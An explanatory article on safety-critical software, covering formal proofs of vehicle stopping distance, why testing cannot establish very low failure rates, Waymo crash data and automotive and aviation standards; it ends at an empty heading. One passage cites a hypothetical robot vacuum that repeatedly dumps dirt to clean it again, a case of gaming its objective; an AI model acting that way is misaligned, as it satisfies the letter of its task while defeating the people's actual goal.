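# Choosing simpler, verifiable algorithms over probabilistic ones in safety-critical systems

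## The choice between a provable algorithm and a more capable one

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiotherapy machines, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems. Software controls much of what these systems do, and their designers often have to choose between two algorithms for the same job. One handles more situations, or handles them more accurately, while the other is less capable but engineers can prove that it will not cause a particular kind of accident.

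The more capable candidate is now often a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by a programmer. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, explains that engineers want such programs in safety-critical systems because machine learning lets a system operate in "open worlds", meaning surroundings that nobody has fully mapped and modelled in advance. A city street is an open world, unlike a fenced production line, where most conditions are known beforehand.

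### A vehicle that must stop

A driverless vehicle on a private road with stationary obstacles can illustrate the basic terms of safety engineering.

A hazard is a condition of the system in which a harmful accident can happen. The textbook chapter *Safety* adds that a hazard is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. Here the hazard is that the vehicle is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance. It may still steer around the obstacle, but it can no longer stop in time. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and training material from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Safety in this sense is a matter of degree, and society decides how much risk is acceptable.

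A safety requirement states what a system must or must never do to prevent a hazard or keep it from causing harm. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a guide to the main cross-industry standard, divides these requirements into those that describe a function, such as stopping before an obstacle, and those that describe its integrity, meaning how dependably it must work when needed. Standards grade integrity requirements in levels, which set how rigorous the evidence for a function must be. The best-known scale runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies give the example of traffic lights, which might need SIL 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls, which might need SIL 4.

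A specification states a requirement precisely, usually in mathematical form. An example is "the distance between the vehicle and every obstacle is always greater than zero." "The vehicle should not collide with obstacles" is too imprecise, because a reader could take it to permit a collision when the alternatives are worse. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its specification under stated assumptions.

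Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, carried out such a proof for almost exactly this vehicle. Their controller may brake at any time. It may accelerate only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the current speed, b the braking deceleration, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time that can pass before the controller decides again. The term v²/(2b) is the distance the vehicle needs to brake to a standstill from its present speed. The rest covers the worst that can happen between two decisions: the vehicle accelerates at full power for the whole of ε, and must then brake away the speed it has gained as well. At 20 metres per second, with b = 8 and A = 2 metres per second squared and a decision every tenth of a second, the condition comes to 25 +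 2.5 = 27.5 metres. With a decision every half second it comes to about 37.8 metres.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. The invariant here is d > v²/(2b), which means the vehicle always has room to stop. It holds when the vehicle starts from rest at some distance from the obstacle. Braking preserves it because each metre travelled under full braking reduces both the distance to the obstacle and the remaining braking distance by a metre. Accelerating preserves it because the test above allows acceleration only when there is enough extra room. So the distance never reaches zero. Mitsch and colleagues checked the argument with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, leaving v, b, A and ε as symbols. The theorem therefore covers every combination of their values,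 whereas a track test at 20 metres per second provides evidence only for that speed.

### What the designer trades

For an algorithm a, let T(a) be the set of tasks it performs well enough to be useful, and let C(a) be the set of claims about it that engineers can prove with the tools and time they have. The choice is hard when the more capable algorithm has the larger T, but the simpler one's C contains a claim that the capable one's C does not. If one algorithm is at least as good on both counts, engineers can choose it without a trade-off.

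Whether C contains the safety requirement R matters more than how many claims it contains. For example, proofs about a program's memory use don't show that the vehicle will stop. A designer who insists on proof chooses, from the algorithms with R in C(a), the one with the largest T(a). If none of them does enough, the designer can narrow the operating envelope (the conditions, such as speed, weather and surroundings, under which the guarantee holds) or combine algorithms.

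C(a) is also limited to what people can prove, which is less than what is true. A neural network might never miss an obstacle on a particular road, but without a proof the engineer cannot know that. C(a) grows as verification tools improve, so a choice that was right ten years ago may be worth reconsidering.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes turning parts of what a trained system has learned into formally verified code as a form of "capability reduction". The conversion can leave out abilities that are hard to write as explicit code. For example, a physicist who has discovered a way to steer a rocket can typically write it down as a program, but cannot write down the procedure by which they recognise their own mother.

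The vehicle also loses the ability to do some tasks. With a camera and a good neural network, it could tell a concrete block from a drifting plastic bag and drive on through the bag. The inequality treats whatever the range sensor reports as an obstacle, so the vehicle brakes for both. The proof itself causes some further losses. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measured distance along the two coordinate axes separately, which can overstate the room needed by a factor of up to √2. For an obstacle on the diagonal, the 27.5 metres become about 39. Their basic condition also ignores direction, so an obstacle close behind the vehicle prevents it from accelerating, just as one ahead does. Engineers use the term conservativeness for the extent to which a safety mechanism forbids or interrupts behaviour that would have been safe. Better models reduce it but usually make the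 proof harder.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People often call the capable algorithm probabilistic and the provable one deterministic. "Probabilistic" has at least three meanings here, and they have different consequences for safety.

"Probabilistic" can mean that an algorithm makes random choices while it runs. For example, a motion planner that generates random candidate paths and keeps the best may produce different routes on two runs from the same position.

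"Probabilistic" can mean that an algorithm was learned from data. Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Training usually involves randomness, but the finished model can be deterministic. Learning alone also doesn't prevent engineers from proving how a component will behave. For example, a straight line fitted to braking measurements is learned, and anyone can work out what it will predict for every speed.

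Finally, it can mean that the algorithm is correct only at some rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this exact. Let f(x) be the right answer for input x, N(x) the network's answer, and O(x) the probability that x turns up in use, which engineers call the operational profile. The error rate is then

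G = Σ O(x), summed over all inputs x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

Bensalem and colleagues point out that this equals the probability of failure on demand, a quantity in the standard IEC 61508 that safety engineers already use. The formula shows that the rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 0.1% of clear scenes and 4% of foggy ones. Its overall error rate is about 0.3% if 5% of scenes are foggy, but about 1.3% if 30% are.

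A component is also called probabilistic when engineers know its correctness only as a rate or likelihood, and this meaning matters most for safety. Such a component is not automatically ruled out, since brakes, relays and processors also fail at some rate, and integrity levels exist partly to deal with that. The difficulty is establishing the rate. Bensalem and colleagues argue that ordinary software can reach ultra-high reliability because its designers have a specification to build and check against, and that learned models are unlikely to do so because they have none.

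### Deterministic, simple, interpretable, verifiable

An algorithm is deterministic if it gives the same output for the same input and internal state. It is simple if it has few parts, and interpretable if a person can read it and understand why it produces its output. It is verifiable if a formal proof, or an analysis that covers every permitted input, is feasible in practice. An algorithm can have some of these properties without the others, as four cases show, though discussions of safe software tend to treat them as one.

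A trained network whose weights no longer change is deterministic, because running it means multiplying and adding a fixed list of numbers with no random step. However, computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Results can still be repeatable if the right conditions are fixed. *DiFR* (2025), on checking the outputs of language models, cites deterministic routines that give identical results whenever the model, the implementation and the device stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes operations whose order varies between runs from those whose order is fixed but differs across hardware, and reports outputs that matched bit for bit once the relevant conditions were fixed. These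 more recent papers suggest that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) overstates the problem when it claims that parallel execution always makes results non-deterministic. A braking computer that runs one program on one type of processor comes close to meeting the conditions for repeatability. Repeatability helps in investigating accidents, but it doesn't prevent a network from missing a pedestrian, and the network will repeat that error whenever it receives the same input. Proving that it misses no pedestrians is much harder because so many parameters interact.

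A randomized algorithm can also have a proof. Freivalds's algorithm checks whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B without redoing the multiplication. It picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. If C is correct, the test always passes. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j. Changing only position j of r then changes (AB − C)r, which must be zero for the test to pass, so at most one of any two vectors that differ only in that position can pass. A wrong product therefore passes a single test with probability at most 1/2, and 30 independent tests with probability at most 1/2³⁰, which is less than one in a billion. This bound holds for every possible input because the only chance involved is in the choice of r, which the designer controls. The network's error rate, by contrast, depends on which inputs it receives in use.

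Suppose an engineer replaces the braking formula with a table of four million entries (1,000 distances by 200 speeds by 20 road conditions), each marked "brake" or "may accelerate". The table is not simple, and it is too long for anyone to read through, but a short program can compare every entry with the stopping-distance formula in seconds. This check does not cover readings that fall between entries. However, if the software always rounds the distance down, the speed up and the road condition towards the more slippery, the entry it uses is at least as cautious as the true situation requires.

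A short rule can be readable and still wrong. Suppose the rule is "Brake when an obstacle is within 20 metres". At 20 metres per second the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so the rule causes a crash, and a verification tool would return that speed and distance as a counterexample. Such a tool would not catch a mistake in the specification itself. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. It could be proven to follow its instruction, but the specification should have required a clean floor.

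| Case | Deterministic | Simple | Interpretable | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, fixed weights | Yes, on fixed hardware and software | No | No | With difficulty, if at all |
| Freivalds's algorithm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: proved error bound |
| Table of four million braking decisions | Yes | No | Entry by entry only | Yes: complete check |
| "Brake within 20 metres" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: the check shows it is wrong |

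Verifiable, as the bottom row illustrates, means that engineers can get an answer. The answer may be no.

Simplicity is still useful because it usually makes an algorithm easier to analyze and mistakes in its specification easier to notice. But it is only one way to make an algorithm verifiable, as the table of braking decisions shows.

### What a proof needs, and what perception lacks

Computer scientists write the claim that system M satisfies property P as M ⊨ P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that for systems that interact with their environment, engineers often add a model of that environment, E, to make their assumptions explicit. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), the verifier likewise takes the system, the environment and the property. It returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. Besides the algorithm, a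 proof therefore needs a specification, a model of the environment, and an analysis that finishes in reasonable time.

A sound proof is most likely to depart from real conditions in its model of the surroundings. The vehicle's theorem assumes that obstacles stay still and that the brakes deliver at least b. On a wet surface that halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it starts braking 27.5 metres from the obstacle, as the theorem allows, it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when the brakes deliver at least b. Engineers can weaken an assumption, but doing so has drawbacks. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for obstacles that move at up to a known speed V. With V at 2 metres per second, the required distance in the example rises from 27.5 to about 32.8 metres. The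 guarantee is also weaker, because something may still run into the vehicle once it is standing still. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that a model of a car in rush-hour traffic would have to include.

The stopping proof involves a handful of symbols and the table has a few million entries, so both are tractable. But the work needed for an exact proof about a neural network can grow extremely fast with the network's size.

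Perception tasks often fail before either of these difficulties arises, because the specification is missing. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) try to write down the obvious requirement for a car's camera system, that it detects every pedestrian in every image that contains them. Stating this formally requires a description of all images that contain pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle, and no such description exists. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few grids depict anything, and nobody can say in terms of pixel values which ones do. The problem is also circular, because a formula that correctly picked out the pedestrians in an image would already be the detector the engineers wanted to build.

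Defining "pedestrian" in words does not fully specify what a program must recognize. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and notes that "person" may be closer to what the designer meant, but that the concept is still far from an array of numbers. It concludes that in some cases the data may be the only way to specify the function. However, a data set specifies the right answer only for the examples in it.

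The obstacle is perception rather than neural networks as such. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast camera images with the inputs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The inputs to ACAS Xu are quantities with a defined meaning, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so engineers can write its safety properties as inequalities, and other researchers have proved several such properties for a neural network version. For image classifiers, most proofs concern a different property, local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a particular image and for every image that differs from it by less than a set amount. Local robustness belongs to C(a), but it is not R, because a network that overlooks a pedestrian can satisfy it by still overlooking the pedestrian when the pixels change slightly.

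Researchers have found partial substitutes for the missing specification. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include a driving simulator in the proof. The simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian stands, so the requirement can be expressed, but only for pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts, which give a range for the network's estimate in each true state of the vehicle, chosen so that the controller stays safe with any estimate in the range. Engineers check on data whether the network keeps to the contract, but do not prove it. Miao and colleagues learned a reversed form of the contract, from estimates back to possible true states, and made the controller act on the riskiest state in the set. In 45 simulated car-following scenarios in which the original system had violated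 safety, the correction preserved safety in 33 and lengthened completion times by 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to places where the learned contract did not match the network's real behaviour, which is where a proof would have been needed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses statistical bounds on the perception error in a formal analysis of the vehicle's motion. The result holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and only as long as the data behind the bounds resemble the conditions of use.

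Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying what the whole vehicle should do, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is often easy, whereas specifying what an object recogniser should do may be impossible. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, similarly observe that safety requirements for current systems concern objects, distances and timing, not pixels. A requirement at that level does not mention the neural network, so a different and simpler component can be responsible for meeting it.

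### Replacing the capable algorithm or supervising it

The simpler component can take that responsibility by replacing the neural network entirely. The vehicle then follows a marked lane, measures the distance ahead and obeys the inequality. The proof covers everything the vehicle does, but it can do only what the simple algorithm can do. This suits functions that are already narrow, such as an emergency stop or the steering of a rocket.

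Under supervision, the capable algorithm stays in charge most of the time. A neural network proposes a speed and a path, and the verified component checks each proposal against the inequality and applies the brakes if the check fails. The general practice is called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one before recovery becomes impossible. Zheng and colleagues build their proposal for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models on this kind of arrangement. *Safe-SDL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to laboratories where AI plans experiments and machines carry them out. It concentrates the critical safety logic in small, formally verified components and allows the rest of the system more freedom.

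The same theorem can serve either purpose. Mitsch and colleagues did not specify how the robot chooses its curve, so their result applies to any planner, learned or not, whose choices pass the test. They also describe how to turn the proof into a monitor that runs on the real robot. Supervision is meant to keep most of the capable algorithm's T, along with the one claim in C that matters.

This works only if the supervisor has the authority and time to act, a source of information it can trust, and something simple to check. If the distance d comes from the same neural network that has just failed to detect a concrete block, the supervisor will approve the acceleration, because the proof applies to the reported distance instead of the real one. Stopping distance is simple to check, but whether a program has overlooked a tumour in a scan is not, because the only known way to check is to have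 another probabilistic component or a radiologist read the scan again.

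## Why testing cannot show that a learned component fails rarely enough

No simple monitor can check whether a neural network has overlooked a tumour, but engineers can measure how often the network is wrong. If tests showed that it almost never was, the missing proof might not matter. The argument against relying on such tests is older than today's neural networks:

1. Some functions must fail less than about once in a billion hours.
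2. If a component has no proof, engineers must judge it by testing.
3. No practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate that low.
4. These functions therefore need another kind of evidence.

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a US requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement as they quote it excluded software faults, but they argue that if the number came from an analysis of acceptable risk, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design errors.

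For learned components, the National Academies report states that verification "is forced to rely on testing", because formal methods do not scale to large networks. Even a perfect track record for the development method gives limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects and engineers know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve.

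### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a component failing at rate λ would pass it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

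The same reasoning works for separate trials. If a component fails each trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a driverless vehicle detects a pedestrian dummy in all of 1,000 staged encounters, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3 in 1,000.

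Testers would need 30,000 encounters to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and at one encounter a minute the test would take three weeks. Testing on that scale is practical, and it suits functions that act only on demand, such as shutting down a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which the lowest failure probability anyone may assume for safety-critical software is 1 in 10,000 per demand.

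Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA by calculating the expected time to the first failure in testing. They allow the system a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the first failure is expected after 1.14 million years of testing one unit, or 114 years of testing 10,000 units in parallel. They add that stopping at the first failure leaves very large statistical errors, so a convincing test would take longer.

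Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could extrapolate a program's failure rate from debugging. The program should fail less often each time testers fix a bug, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to that improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend to the aviation requirement for a program that handles ten inputs a second. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the experiment's six programs, the projected time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

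Progress slows because testing first finds the faults that often cause errors, leaving those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a failure-free record lets an observer predict. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief that changes with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the component, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

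R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A component with a constant failure rate of λ per hour has a probability e^(−λt) of surviving t hours. If we treat all failure rates as equally plausible before a test, we can calculate the component's chance of survival by averaging e^(−λt) over the rates, weighted by how plausible each is after the test. A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

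An observer with prior knowledge can be more confident than one without it, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior knowledge. In one published example, the observer wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer essentially has to believe in that 50% chance before the test begins.

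For a short conventional program, a strong prior belief that it is reliable can be reasonable, because the program might contain no faults. Suppose engineers have good grounds to think there is a 90% chance that it is fault-free, and that otherwise it fails about once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours (about 3.4 years) without a failure, the probability that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.55%. This result depends heavily on the failure rate they assume for a faulty program. If they assumed one failure in 100 million hours, the test would barely change their belief.

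Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this reasoning can apply to machine learning, because failures of trained models "are too easy to find". Once engineers have seen a network misclassify an image, they know it is not perfect and have to estimate its failure rate instead.

### When the model or its surroundings change

These calculations assume that the component and its conditions of use stay the same. A fix breaks that assumption even if it removes a known fault, because it may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time. The old version's record keeps some value if the two versions are similar enough, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Versions of a neural network are even harder to compare, because retraining can change every weight at once and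 leaves no short list of edited lines to inspect.

Learned components also need frequent changes. The National Academies report explains that a system in an open world must keep adapting as it meets new things. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, engineers have to collect data on it and retrain the perception system. Machine learning is attractive for an open world, but these changes keep making the test record out of date.

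A change of surroundings can weaken the evidence even if the network stays the same. Suppose a component completes the full 3 billion hours without failing, and 1% of those hours were foggy. Those 30 million hours show only that its failure rate in fog is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a bound a hundred times weaker than the one for all hours combined. An operator who moves the vehicle to a permanently foggy coast can rely only on the weaker bound. The National Academies report describes the same problem in medicine, where a hospital serving military veterans or people in rural areas uses an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

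In simulation, a data centre running 100,000 vehicles at ten times real speed would accumulate 3 billion test hours in about four months. Those hours would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the images and situations that the simulator generates. To apply the result to real roads, engineers would need to show that the simulator reproduces the rare conditions in which the network fails, and they may not know what those conditions are.

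### Harms common enough to count

The argument is much weaker when the harm is more common than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini recognised this and gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail frequently enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Driving is similar, and fleets of driverless cars now cover enough distance to compare their safety with that of human drivers.

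The largest published record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

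| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | No comparison | No comparison | Not established |

At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. Human drivers would then be involved in a serious crash about once every 230,000 hours. This is more than 4,000 times as often as once in a billion hours, so a few years of driving can produce a clear result. Chance alone could produce a count as low as three if the long-run average for this distance were as high as 8.8, but that would still be about 85% below the 58 expected for human drivers. For these streets, the data are enough to show fewer injuries in general, and fewer serious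 injuries and deaths taken together, than with the average driver.

These figures do not show whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over the 271 million miles Waymo has covered, and would have none about 7% of the time by chance. At that rate, even a fleet with no fatal crashes over that distance could not show with 95% confidence that it was better. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report on the September 2026 figures, also notes that the company does not have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes.

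The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, has independently checked part of Waymo's record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile that people would normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs (2026) gives the sample size as about 50 million driverless miles and lists the results by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, a figure IIHS gave with a caution. The study covers fewer miles than Waymo's own analysis and counts many crashes without injuries, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

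Researchers can't yet do the same for the rest of the industry. They need driverless mileage to calculate a crash rate, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes it.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in each area, including drunk and tired ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human's car may also be old, so the results may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The human figures exclude freeways, the cities have little snow, and Waymo has not been able to adjust for the time of day. These problems limit where the result applies, though they don't make a 95% reduction look like an error.

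The figures also describe complete vehicles, with all their sensors and safeguards, so they do not give the failure rate of any learned component inside them. They became available only after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo decides whether to release a software version using a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

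Fleet data are therefore enough to measure road injury rates, but not to show that a system meets aviation-style requirements. The fleet added about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, and at 20 miles per hour, it would take about 300 years to drive for 3 billion hours, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

### Proving a statement about the error rate

Bensalem and colleagues propose proving a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof of correctness. The guarantee is a limit on how often a learned component is wrong, with a stated level of confidence. Engineers would first search for failures and use them to improve the model. When it stops improving, they would establish the guarantee for the finished version, then use formal methods to work out what it implies for the whole system. Much of this is still research, including the specification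 languages that would connect a network's error rate to a vehicle's behaviour.

A test can provide such a guarantee even if the component fails some cases. If a detector misses 30 of 30,000 randomly sampled pedestrians, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 0.14%. The calculation is sound, but it depends on several assumptions about the data.

Testing requires a right answer for every input, to compare with the network's output. If two experts label the same scan differently, training cannot remove all of the error. The test inputs must also be a random sample from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the component will receive in use. In an open world nobody knows that mix exactly, and it may change after the test.

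The standard calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 images in an hour, but 200 consecutive frames of the same pedestrian are much closer to one trial than to 200. Engineers who count frames instead of encounters will claim far more confidence than the data justify.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee needs as many samples as any other test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program handling ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs to meet their mission requirement. By the rule of three, showing that it does would take about 10¹⁵ independent samples without a failure.

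Statistical guarantees are more useful when the system can tolerate more failures from the learned component. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not depend on ultra-reliable software. A neural network might then need to be right only 999 times in 1,000, which engineers can test, while a separate mechanism handles its errors. But engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates to get the rate for the whole system unless they have grounds to believe that the network and the mechanism fail independently.

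The separate mechanism needs its own evidence, which a proof does not automatically provide. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes even if its assumptions match the real surroundings. In 1993, they thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which this was already true. The certification guidelines for airliner software that they quote set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The guidelines describe good practice and documentation instead.

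## How safety standards favour simple algorithms

Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so standards for safety-critical software require other evidence, mostly about how engineers specified, built and checked the program. Engineers can produce nearly all of this evidence for a short hand-written program but not for a neural network. This pushes designers towards simpler algorithms even where a standard does not mention machine learning.

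### From a hazard to an algorithm

The National Academies report describes the usual sequence. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and choose a safeguard. They then write safety requirements, design a system to meet them, and verify that it does. The integrity level is based on the risk estimate and applies to the requirement through every later step.

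ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a table to turn the estimate into a level. Engineers score the severity of the harm (S, from 1 to 3) and the exposure (E, from 1 to 4), meaning how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. They also score controllability (C, from 1 to 3), where 3 means the people involved can hardly avoid the harm. The table then gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. Functions below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) explains that they need only a normal quality process.

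*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the table, in which each entry depends only on the sum S + E + C. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B, 7 means ASIL A, and anything lower means QM. Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for obstacles on ordinary roads. The harm can be fatal (severity 3), the car meets obstacles constantly (exposure 4) and no driver can step in (controllability 3), so the level is ASIL D. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the controllability score would fall to 2 and the level to ASIL C. Designers can also reduce exposure, for example by keeping the vehicles in sunny, dry regions.

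Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, note that hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required safety integrity level is the same whether the system uses a stopping-distance formula or a neural network. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how the level then carries through the design, with each new requirement taking the highest level of any requirement it derives from.

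The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) assigned to software determines which methods apply to it. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. For error handling, it highly recommends only graceful degradation at ASIL C, and also independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. A designer who cannot apply the methods for a given level to an algorithm has to change the algorithm or move the requirement to another component.

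### The evidence behind airborne software

DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, grades software from level E up to level A, which is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its requirements for traceability, structural coverage and worst-case timing matter most for the choice of algorithm.

Traceability links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and links each piece of code back to the requirement it serves. In the stopping example, the requirement "keep enough room to brake" leads to one inequality, and every term in it has a reason.

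Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the rule "brake if the obstacle is near and getting nearer, or if the sensor has failed". Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

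| Near | Getting nearer | Sensor failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
| Yes | No | No | Do not brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

The first two rows differ only in "near", the first and third only in "getting nearer", and the last two only in "sensor failed". The result changes in each pair.

Worst-case timing is the longest the program can take to respond. The stopping formula depends directly on it, because a vehicle with a slower controller needs more clear road to stop.

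A neural network can meet requirements for bounded running time and statement coverage, but the coverage means little. A fully connected network with a million weights performs the same two million or so multiplications and additions for every input, so engineers can bound its running time more easily than that of a planner that searches until it finds a route. Because the operations are the same for every input, a single image can run every statement in the program, giving engineers full statement coverage when they have only tested how the network handles that image.

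The network fails on traceability because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 and not 0.41. The training data serve as the network's specification, so engineers can trace a requirement to a collection of images but no further into the program.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, conclude that the field has no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components or to demonstrate their assurance. They expect a learned component working alone to be acceptable only where the safety requirements are minimal. For more demanding requirements, they use an older aviation pattern in which a simple monitor is developed to assurance level A and the complex function it monitors is developed to a lower level, such as C. This pattern is of limited help with learned components because level C still requires the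 developer to trace requirements into the code.

### Splitting a requirement between two channels

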